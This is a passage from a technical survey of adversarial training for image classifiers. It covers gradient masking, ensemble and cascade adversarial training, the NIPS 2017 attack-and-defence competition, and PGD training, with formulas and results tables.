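The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out a less worrying explanation for the weak one-step attack, that the loss was nearly flat around the image. The loss there had become steeper, and its slope no longer led to the harmful inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients misdirect the attack, but harmful inputs still exist.

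Step-LL images computed on the defended Inception v3 were easier to classify, even for networks without any defence. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the Step-LL images computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but 31.1% of those computed on the defended one. If the defended network had merely learned to recognize Step-LL images, the images computed on it would have stayed just as hard for other networks.

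Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of the full permitted size each make the network misclassify an image. For each of 500 correctly classified images, they searched up to 100 directions chosen for their alignment with the gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 directions that caused an error. On the defended network, with a budget of 10 or more, about 80% had none, and most of the others had at least 90. The 80% are not necessarily safe, because the search relies on the gradient and a misleading gradient would give the same result.

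The effect also appeared on MNIST, where the group trained several small networks with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The ratio of the FGSM loss to the iterative attack's loss started between 17% and 49% and ended between 0% and 16%. The network that kept the highest ratio had only fully connected layers and stayed close to linear, so one gradient still described it fairly well. Another network kept a ratio of 8% when the group switched off random input pixels during training, but only 1% otherwise. Switching off pixels presumably makes the attacks more varied. The group did not try this on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there considerably.

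### A random step before the gradient

If a small dip next to the image hides the harmful direction, the attacker can step out of the dip before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack R+Step-LL. It moves every pixel up or down at random by α, then spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary Step-LL step from the new point:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal N(0, I)\big), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL})\big)$$

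𝒩(0, I) is an independent normal random number for each pixel, and the attack uses only its sign. R+FGSM is the same attack with the true label and a plus sign before the second step. Both attacks need only one gradient, and the experiments used an α of half ε. In the one-pixel example, a random step of +0.05 leads to a point where the slope is 19, and the second step reaches the loss of 2.0. If the random step is −0.05, the attack gives the harmless result again.

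The next table compares R+Step-LL with plain Step-LL and an iterative attack with two gradient steps, again by top-1 error at a budget of 16.

| Network under attack | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
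| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error of the defended Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8% without computing any more gradients. It also beat the two-step attack on this network, so a first step in a random direction was more useful to the attacker than a first step along the gradient. The defended Inception ResNet v2 was more robust, and the two-step attack was the stronger one there. The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, whose loss is apparently less smooth near the data too. But it made attacks transfer less well. R+Step-LL examples computed on Inception v4 gave the defended Inception v3 an error of 31.4%, compared with 36.3% for Step-LL.

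As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues tried training on the randomized attack, using R+FGSM on MNIST for 100 epochs. The network classified over 90% of R+FGSM images correctly but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. The random step had revealed hidden harmful inputs, but training with it did not remove them. One-step training with random starts was more successful from 2019 on.

### Taking the attacks from other models

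The model can reach the degenerate solution because the same weights control both the defence and the attack. A strong iterative attack is much harder to weaken. Mądry and colleagues relied on this in the same year, but their method needed far more computation per training step.

Another option is to train a separate network as the attacker. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) built networks that turn an image into an adversarial example in one pass. Each network was trained to make a fixed classifier predict one chosen wrong class. They suggested using a set of these attackers in adversarial training. The trainer would keep only the attacked images that still fooled the classifier and stayed close to the original, and would replace any attacker that stopped producing such images with a newly trained one. Replacing attackers might well be necessary, because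 they fitted their targets closely. On MNIST, one set of attackers fooled the classifier it had trained against 82.5% of the time, but fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. Baluja and Fischer did not test the scheme as a defence. Tramèr and colleagues expected that a trained attacker would need careful tuning, because either side could overpower the other and produce a similar degenerate result.

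They chose a simpler method, ensemble adversarial training, which takes part of the attacks from models that the training cannot affect:

1. Choose one or more source models that have already finished training, and freeze their weights. The first ensemble-trained Inception v3 used an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, and a second version added Inception ResNet v2. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 used ordinary copies of Inception v3 and of itself.
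2. For each batch, pick the source of the attacks at random from the frozen models and the model in training.
3. Compute Step-LL attacks on that source for half the images in the batch, and put them in place of the originals.
4. Update the weights of the model in training on the mixed batch, then go on to the next.

When the source is the model in training, the trainer computes a new attack for each batch, as before. A frozen model's gradients at the clean images don't change, so the trainer can compute them for the whole training set in advance. Step-LL uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so one stored sign per pixel is enough for every ε. With two frozen models, only one batch in three then needs a new attack gradient, so a batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary one-step adversarial training.

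Tramèr and colleagues did not use this saving. They kept all the models in memory on 50 machines and cut the batch from 32 images to 16 to make room. Training converged more slowly because of both the smaller batches and the harder transferred attacks. The two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

Attacks generated on the frozen models thus resemble the fixed attack sets of earlier experiments, but they serve a different purpose. Ensemble training is meant to defend against attackers who generate their examples on another model, and those attackers can't adapt to the defended weights either.

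### Results on ImageNet and MNIST

For the main test, Tramèr and colleagues computed attacks on three models not used in training: Inception v4, an older version of ResNet with 50 layers, and a 101-layer ResNet. They used Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD, for 20 attacks in all. The last column of the table gives each network's highest error under any of these attacks, again at a budget of 16.

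| Network | Training | Clean error | White-box Step-LL error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
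| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst transfer error of Inception v3 from 40.8% to 34.0% and raised its clean error from 22.0% to 23.6%. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transfer error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, and the clean error rose by only 0.4 points. The longer training probably explains little of this, since Inception ResNet v2 trained for 175 passes and an ordinary network of that design needs about 160. FGSM was the strongest attack in the set. The iterative attacks transferred poorly, as they had in 2016, and attacking all three source models at once did no better than attacking them one by one.

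Adding a third frozen model to the training of Inception v3 lowered the worst transfer error by only another 0.6 points, while the error on white-box Step-LL images rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. The network was now the source of its own attacks in a quarter of the batches, down from a third. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from decoupling the attacks from the model being trained, and that more variety among the sources helps only marginally. The comparison rests on a single pair of networks, but the MNIST results mostly agree with it. One frozen model was usually enough for a good result there, and three sometimes did better, though the gains varied between designs. The worst transfer error of one design fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one frozen model and to 14.5% with three. For the fully connected design, it rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one and fell to 29.8% with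 three.

Gradient masking also weakened. Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on Inception v3 with two frozen models and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. On Inception ResNet v2, the ratio rose from 8% to 14%. The two-step iterative attack was again stronger than R+Step-LL, so the first gradient was again useful to the attacker.

None of this made the networks robust to an attacker who has their weights. White-box iterative attacks and R+Step-LL still succeeded about as often as against the 2016 network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested the ensemble-trained Inception v3 with attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, with a budget of up to 16. Under the strongest of these attacks, it was 1.3% accurate, no better than a network with Step-LL training alone. Unmasked gradients are a better basis for testing a network, but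 a white-box attacker can use them too.

### What the theorem promises

Tramèr and colleagues also give a guarantee for attacks the network was not trained on. Informally, if the network withstands the attacks from the frozen models, its error on a future transfer attack is bounded, provided that this attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training.

They derive it from the theory of domain adaptation, which asks how a model trained on data from several sources will do on data from a new one. Each frozen model counts as a source, and the future attacker, written A*, as the new one. To keep the proof simple, they assume that the network trains only on N attacked images, drawn equally from the frozen models. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

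$$\sup_{h}\big|\hat R(h, A_{\text{train}}) - R(h, A^*)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the largest gap, over all networks h of the chosen design, between the average loss on the training attacks and the expected loss under the future attack. R_N measures how flexible the design is, roughly how well such networks could fit random labels. Both R_N and the last term shrink towards zero as N grows.

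The discrepancy, disc, does not shrink with more data. For one source, it is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks, between how often the two networks give the same answer on that source's attacks and how often they do so on the future attacks. These values are then averaged over the sources. The discrepancy is small when networks rank in much the same order under the future attack as under the training attacks, so if the training attacks hurt one network much more than another, the future attack should too.

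An attack computed on the finished network breaks this condition, because it does most harm to that network, which the training attacks hardly affect. The guarantee therefore doesn't help against white-box attackers, and it may not help much against transfer attacks on ImageNet either. A very flexible design can include two networks that agree on nearly all of one attack's images and on almost none of another's. The discrepancy is then close to 1, and the bound permits nearly any error rate. Tramèr and colleagues accept that stronger guarantees seem out of reach at this scale and rely on experiments. But their three test models were close relatives of the models they had trained with, and all had ordinary training, so attackers who chose their source models differently would be a harder test.

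### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, provided such attackers within months. Google Brain invited teams to submit programs that attack image classifiers and programs that defend them (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The organizers ran every attack against every defence. For each batch of 100 images, they drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random and clipped each attacked image to stay within it. The attacks could not query the defences. A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all attacks.

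The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 took part as a baseline. In the first development round of August 2017, it ranked first of 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. The organizers had chosen easy images, and the network classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points.

Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights, and other teams could compute attacks on it directly. In the final round, with 107 defences and 156 attacks, the unmodified network came 56th. It averaged 77.3%, and the most damaging attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. Many teams had built their defences on top of it, and these did much better:

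| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained network (team iyswim) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the ensemble-trained network (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

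The winning team attacked images through many different models and used them to train a network that removes the perturbation before classification. Its defence had the highest average accuracy, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. A real attacker would presumably pick whichever attack works, so worst-case accuracy is more informative than the average. The highest worst-case accuracy of any defence was only 53.6%, achieved by Rafael Moraes's entry.

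The ensemble-trained network doesn't fully explain the 53.6%, since on its own it fell to 1.9%. The attackers had its weights but did not know what preprocessing a team had added. An experiment by another entrant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, suggests how much this mattered. Attacks computed on four defended networks, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, fooled that network 94.4% of the time. When he first smoothed the attacked images with a median filter, the rate fell to 30.6%. An attacker who knew about the filter could have allowed for it, and some competitors developed smoother perturbations that got past such filters.

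The competition also produced the harder transfer attacks that the theorem's condition excludes. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, computed attacks on seven networks at once, two of them adversarially trained. At a budget of 16, these attacks fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, which were not among the seven, 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues had measured worst transfer errors of 34.0% and 33.4% for the same two networks. The test images differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that robustness to attacks computed on ordinary models does not carry over to attacks computed partly on defended ones. Kannan and colleagues found further evidence of this in 2018, when an attack they computed on a network with multi-step adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3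 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe, but did not test, an attack that queries the model. If the model returns its confidence in each class, an attacker can make tiny changes to the input, estimate the gradient from how the confidences change, and then run R+FGSM.

Some later work still defends specifically against transfer attacks. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that white-box attackers are unrealistic and that a practical defence should concentrate on attacks computed on publicly available models. They tested their defence with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet it was 62% accurate under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and it lost almost no clean accuracy. The adversarially trained model, however, was trained for the harder task of resisting an attacker who has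 its weights.

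## 2017: cascade adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training takes its outside attacks from undefended networks, so it does little to prepare a network for attacks computed on a defended one. Taesik Na, Jong Hwan Ko and Saibal Mukhopadhyay of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied such attacks in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* and used their findings to develop cascade adversarial training. This method first trains a defended network and computes iterative attacks on it, then trains a new network on those stored attacks mixed with fresh one-step attacks.

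### Transfer between defended networks

Na and colleagues trained two 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with the Step-LL training of Kurakin and colleagues. They then trained a second pair from different starting weights, computed attacks on that pair, and tested them on the first. The table shows the first pair's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The iterative attack is the basic iterative method.

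| Network under attack | FGSM from an ordinary network | FGSM from a defended network | Iterative attack from an ordinary network | Iterative attack from a defended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Step-LL training | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

FGSM attacks computed on a defended network are weak against both targets, as Tramèr and colleagues had found with Step-LL on ImageNet. The iterative attack, by contrast, is strongest when the source and target had the same kind of training. A tester who used only ordinary source networks would have measured the defended network's accuracy as 55.8% and missed the attack that lowers it to 28.5%.

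The 2.7% is also surprising because on ImageNet, fewer than half of the basic iterative attacks had transferred between two ordinary copies of Inception v3. Iterative attacks evidently do not always transfer poorly.

Na and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the perturbations. Iterative perturbations computed on two defended networks correlated more closely than those computed on one defended and one ordinary network, but all the correlations were small, roughly 0.1 or less.

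### Training on stored attacks

If iterative attacks on one defended network also fool another, a trainer can compute them once and use them to teach the next network. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a source network with one-step adversarial training and freeze its weights.
2. Run the basic iterative attack on the source network for the training images, at every whole-number budget from 1 to 16, and store the results.
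3. Start a new network from the same initial weights as the source network.
4. In each batch of 128 images, use 64 attacked images. Draw some at random from the store and compute the others as fresh Step-LL attacks on the new network.
5. Update the new network's weights, with each attacked image counting 0.3 times as much as a clean one.

The store holds 800,000 attacked images, made from 50,000 training images. The attack takes about 1.25ε steps, so filling the store takes roughly 170 gradient computations per training image. Each batch holds 64 images in both clean and attacked form, so the training run of 94,000 batches made about 120 passes through the data. Recomputing a seven-step attack on every image in every pass would have taken about 840 gradient computations per image. The cascade also needs a trained source network, but one-step training takes little computation.

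The shared initial weights in step 3 make the stored attacks harder for the new network to resist. In the 20-layer experiments, iterative attacks computed on one defended network lowered another's accuracy to 18.2% when the two had started from the same weights, and to 30.4% when they had not. Sharing initial weights matters more in deeper networks. When 110-layer networks started from different weights, a defended target was 73.2% accurate against iterative attacks from another defended network and 70.5% accurate against those from an ordinary network, so attacks from a defended source were no longer stronger. Na and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more freedom, so adversarial training leads them to more varied end states.

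The paper describes the new network as trained from scratch, but its starting weights were not random. Because the starting weights slightly affected the results, the researchers trained a network for ten epochs and used its weights as the common starting point for different training methods.

### The embedding loss

Na and colleagues combine the cascade with a separate penalty on the distance between the network's internal descriptions of the clean image and the attacked one, since a small change to an image should change its description only a little. The description they use is the embedding E, the list of values that the softmax function turns into class probabilities. Penalties on lower layers worked less well.

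The method keeps the clean original of each attacked image in the batch, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had replaced it. For a batch of m images, k of them attacked, the total loss is

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m-k} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\|E_i^{\text{adv}} - E_i\big\|_2^2$$

The large bracket is the familiar mixture of clean and attacked losses, with λ = 0.3. The last term is the new penalty, weighted by λ₂.

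The penalty has two forms, bidirectional and pivot, with the same value but different gradients. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 3 for the clean image and 1 for the attacked one, so it adds 4 to the squared distance. The bidirectional loss pulls the 3 down and the 1 up equally hard. The pivot loss treats the 3 as a constant and only pulls the 1 up, on the reasoning that the clean embedding can serve as the correct answer for the attacked one.

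Neither form uses the label, and a network can reduce either one by shrinking all its embeddings towards zero, which pushes the classes together. On CIFAR-10, raising λ₂ increased accuracy under iterative attacks but lowered clean accuracy. Training diverged when λ₂ was above 0.3, and the main experiments used a value of only 0.0001.

On MNIST, the penalty greatly improved robustness without cascade training. At a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, a network trained with Step-LL was 60.2% accurate under the basic iterative attack. The bidirectional loss raised this to 88.5% and the pivot loss to 88.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.5%. The two losses performed almost equally well, and the CIFAR-10 comparisons use the pivot loss.

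### White-box results on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Na and colleagues trained six 110-layer networks from the same starting weights. Ensemble training used one-step attacks generated from two frozen ordinary networks. The last column shows for how many of 100 test images the Carlini–Wagner attack found no successful perturbation within the budget. This attack uses a long optimization to find the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

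| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative, ε = 2 | Iterative, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4 |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 5 |
| One-step with pivot loss | 92.3% | 91.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 7 |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 91.3% | 54.5% | 66.8% | 38.3% | 16 |
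| Cascade with pivot loss | 91.5% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 15 |

Against the iterative attack at ε = 4, the cascade added 24.2 points to one-step training without the pivot loss and 21.6 points with it. The pivot loss added 11.7 points to one-step training, 17.2 to ensemble training and 9.1 to the cascade. Both ideas seem to help, mostly independently. But the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects, because the source network for both cascades was itself trained with the pivot loss, which may account for some of the 33.4%.

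It is also unclear why cascade training beat ensemble training here. Unlike the ensemble's attacks, the cascade's stored attacks were iterative and came from a defended network that had the same starting weights as the new one. No experiment varied these three factors one at a time. Training a network on stored iterative attacks from an undefended network would have been a useful comparison.

The iterative test is also weak. At ε = 4 it takes five steps of size 1 from the clean image, and the cascade networks had trained on this kind of attack. None of the six networks had trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the cascade's lead disappears under it. At ε = 4, five images survived the attack with cascade training and four with one-step training. With the pivot loss, 15 survived for the cascade and 16 for the ensemble. At ε = 2, also with the pivot loss, 27 survived for the cascade and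 38 for the ensemble.

These counts are rough because Na and colleagues tested only 100 images, ten from each class. They kept the sample small because the attack could take 350,000 steps per image, with up to 2,000 steps for each combination of 7 values of one constant and 25 of another. A count of 15 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 23%, so the difference between 15 and 16 is not meaningful, and the difference between 27 and 38 is only suggestive. The evidence for the pivot loss is somewhat stronger, since adding it raised the count at ε = 4 by ten images for both the ensemble and the cascade. But all the counts at ε = 4 are low, and the outside assessment of the defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) was based on this attack.

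Both the cascade and the ensemble lost accuracy on one-step attacks. Under FGSM at ε = 16, accuracy fell from 95.2% with one-step training to 66.7% with the cascade. The drop is partly a good sign, because 95.2% is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 92.3% and so reflects label leaking. The pivot loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points in the cascade and 1.0 in the ensemble, but did not lower it with one-step training alone. Na and colleagues suspect that training on more varied attacks puts more attacked embeddings near the boundary between classes. Pulling these embeddings back towards their clean counterparts may push clean images of other classes the wrong way.

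### Transfer attacks on the finished networks

Cascade training was meant to help against attacks computed on a defended network. To test this, Na and colleagues trained a second set of 110-layer networks from different starting weights, one for each of the six methods and one with ordinary training. They attacked the first set with iterative attacks computed on each of the seven networks in the second, then swapped the two sets' roles. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the seven source networks at ε = 16.

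| Training | First set as targets | Second set as targets |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 27.9% | 41.0% |
| Ensemble | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| Cascade | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| One-step with pivot loss | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 67.7% | 45.5% |
| Cascade with pivot loss | 63.9% | 40.9% |

The main text reports the first set, where the cascade with pivot loss kept 63.9%, more than twice as much as one-step training but less than the 67.7% of the ensemble with pivot loss. With the roles exchanged, the cascade with pivot loss did no better than one-step training. The ensemble with pivot loss did best on both sets, but on the second it led one-step training by only 4.5 points. The large gains on the first set therefore depended on which networks the attacker had, though two sets of networks are too few to tell how much of the variation is chance.

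Attacks were usually most damaging when computed on ensemble-trained networks. Attacks from one such network lowered the accuracy of the one-step network in the first set to 27.9%, while attacks from another one-step network left it at 73.2%. Na and colleagues suggest that ensemble-trained networks produce more general perturbations because they are trained on more varied ones. Another possible reason is that ensemble training reduces gradient masking, leaving gradients more useful to an attacker.

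The cascade network trained without pivot loss was unexpectedly weak against attacks from ordinary networks. In the first set, such attacks lowered its accuracy to 56.4%, compared with 70.5% for the one-step network. Training on attacks from a defended source had apparently reduced its resistance to the simplest kind of transfer attack. Na and colleagues propose filling the store with attacks from several networks, both ordinary and defended, but they did not try it.

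### What the stale attacks contributed

Only the Step-LL attacks are generated against the current network, and the stored attacks are out of date from the first batch. Adding the stored attacks still raised accuracy under a new five-step attack from 9.2% to 33.4%.

This is probably because the two kinds of attack have opposite weaknesses. The fresh attacks adapt as the new network trains, but it can weaken them through gradient masking. It can't weaken the stored attacks, which took up to 20 steps to compute, but these don't adapt as it changes. The shared starting weights probably keep the stored attacks relevant for longer. The fall in FGSM accuracy fits this explanation, since it suggests that one-step attacks on the cascade network had regained some of their strength.

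A network can still learn the stored images without becoming robust to new ones, as the small Carlini–Wagner counts suggest. A trainer could update the stored images by attacking the finished cascade network, then train a third network on the results. None of the networks in the paper went through this second round.

### Later work

Few later methods build directly on cascade adversarial training. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018), which proposes its own multi-network method, briefly describes the cascade method as related work, and *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* gives it one sentence.

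The observation about transfer has held up better. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that Na and colleagues tested it only between networks of the same design. They repeated the test with nine attacks and 181 models of many designs. At a budget of 8, attacks from ordinary sources raised the error of 66 defended CIFAR-10 models by an average of 2.5 points, while attacks from three defended sources raised it by 7.2 to 9.0 points. For the attack that improved most with a defended source, the increase in error grew from 3.4 to 17.2 points. The robustness of the defended source made no consistent difference. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same pattern with plain PGD across different designs.

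The effect was larger still in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), which used ImageNet and a budget of 16. Adversarially trained models were 48.1% accurate on average against attacks from ordinary models and 13.2% against attacks from other adversarially trained models. Attacks from adversarially trained models were also stronger against ordinary models, which were 26.6% accurate against them and 32.9% accurate against attacks from ordinary models. Na's group and Fenaux's had both found that attacks from ordinary models were far stronger against ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues used a different attack, designed to transfer between model designs, which may explain the disagreement.

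The effect did not require shared starting weights in any of these studies, although Na and colleagues had found that it disappeared without them in 110-layer networks. They had trained their networks only on one-step attacks, and networks trained on stronger attacks may end up more alike.

PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, is the later method closest to cascade training. It trains entirely on PGD attacks computed in advance on fixed public models. For CIFAR-10 it uses one ordinary model, two adversarially trained ones (with different kinds of budget) and one trained to resist image corruption such as noise and blur. This is close to the mixed store that Na's group had proposed. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy under the worst transfer attack by 31.7 points, whereas going from 4 source models to 24 raised it by only about 1 point. With all four source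 models, the network was 88.6% accurate against the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, but a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%.

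## 2017: training against projected gradient descent

Ensemble and cascade training take some of their attacks from other models because a network can learn to weaken one-step attacks on itself. Mądry and colleagues still attacked the network being trained, but replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD). They trained only on the attacked images.

### The algorithm

Write xᵗ for the attacked image after t steps. Each step of PGD computes

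$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x^t,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the projection treats each pixel separately. A pixel that has moved more than ε from its clean value goes back to exactly ε away, and a pixel within the limit stays where it is. Training on one batch takes five steps:

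1. Add an independent random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel of every image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image, using the current weights, and move each pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, then discard the images.

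The basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016 has the same inner loop but starts at the clean image.

The table shows how one pixel changes during the attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. The gradient signs are made up. The pixel's clean value is 100, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 105.

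| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | 106 | − | 104 | 104 |
| 5 | 104 | − | 102 | 102 |
| 6 | 102 | − | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | − | 98 | 98 |

In step 2 the pixel overshoots to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. All the other pixels move at the same time, and by step 3 their changes have reversed the sign of this pixel's gradient, so its value starts to fall. FGSM could not have made this correction because it uses only one gradient. Seven steps are not quite enough here, since three more would bring the pixel to 92, the lowest value the projection allows, if the sign stayed negative. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel by at most 14, but the permitted range is 16 wide, so a longer attack can find images that the training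 attack misses.

The permitted images form a cube around the clean image, with one dimension per pixel. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes the path of an idealized attack with infinitely small steps. The attack follows the gradient until it reaches a face of the cube, then slides along the face, ignoring the pixels that have reached their maximum allowed change.

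PGD training takes more computation than ordinary training, which needs one gradient computation per batch. A CIFAR-10 batch needs seven for the attack and one for the weights. On MNIST, where the attack takes 40 steps, a batch needs 41.

### Is the inner problem tractable?

The loss of a neural network can have many local maxima within the perturbation budget, and a gradient search stops at whichever one it reaches. Earlier groups therefore expected the inner maximization problem to be intractable and replaced it with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the choice of maximum matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

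The final losses of the PGD runs on each image were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained with PGD. The PGD-trained networks had much lower final losses. The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as two random points in the cube, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to each other. The loss dipped along a straight line between two maxima, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So an image has many separate adversarial examples of roughly equal strength, and a single run of PGD usually finds one of them.

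Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the clean image. FGSM can't find these, since it always moves with that gradient.

This result also explains why Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each batch. If most starting points lead to about the same loss, restarting the attack adds computation but gains little. Training also passes through the data many times, and each image gets a new random start on each pass.

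Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't exclude a much higher maximum that few starting points lead to. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a maximum, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts are likely to lead to it. This suggests that attackers who start at random would rarely find it, but an attacker may have a better way to choose a starting point.

### Danskin's theorem

Finding a strong attack solves only the inner problem. The trainer then has to lower the worst-case loss, which is awkward to differentiate because the worst perturbation itself changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s, says how to do it. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss within the budget for one image. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h is

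$$\phi'(\theta;\, h) = \max_{\delta^*}\; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

where the maximum runs over all the perturbations δ* that reach the largest loss. If there is only one, the gradient of φ is simply the ordinary gradient at the attacked image. The trainer can then treat the attacked image as fixed data and ignore its dependence on the weights.

A small example shows why this works. The loss is θδ − δ²/2, where the weight θ and the perturbation δ both lie between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives a slope of δ, which equals θ at the worst perturbation. The two slopes agree because, at a smooth maximum, a tiny shift in δ barely changes the loss.

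The theorem's assumptions don't hold for real networks. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and max-pooling units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. PGD may also find a local maximum rather than the global one. They reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so a weight update should at least lower the loss at that adversarial example. The update may not lower the loss at a worse example elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can mislead training when the attack falls well short of the maximum, and notes that practitioners usually stop the attack early.

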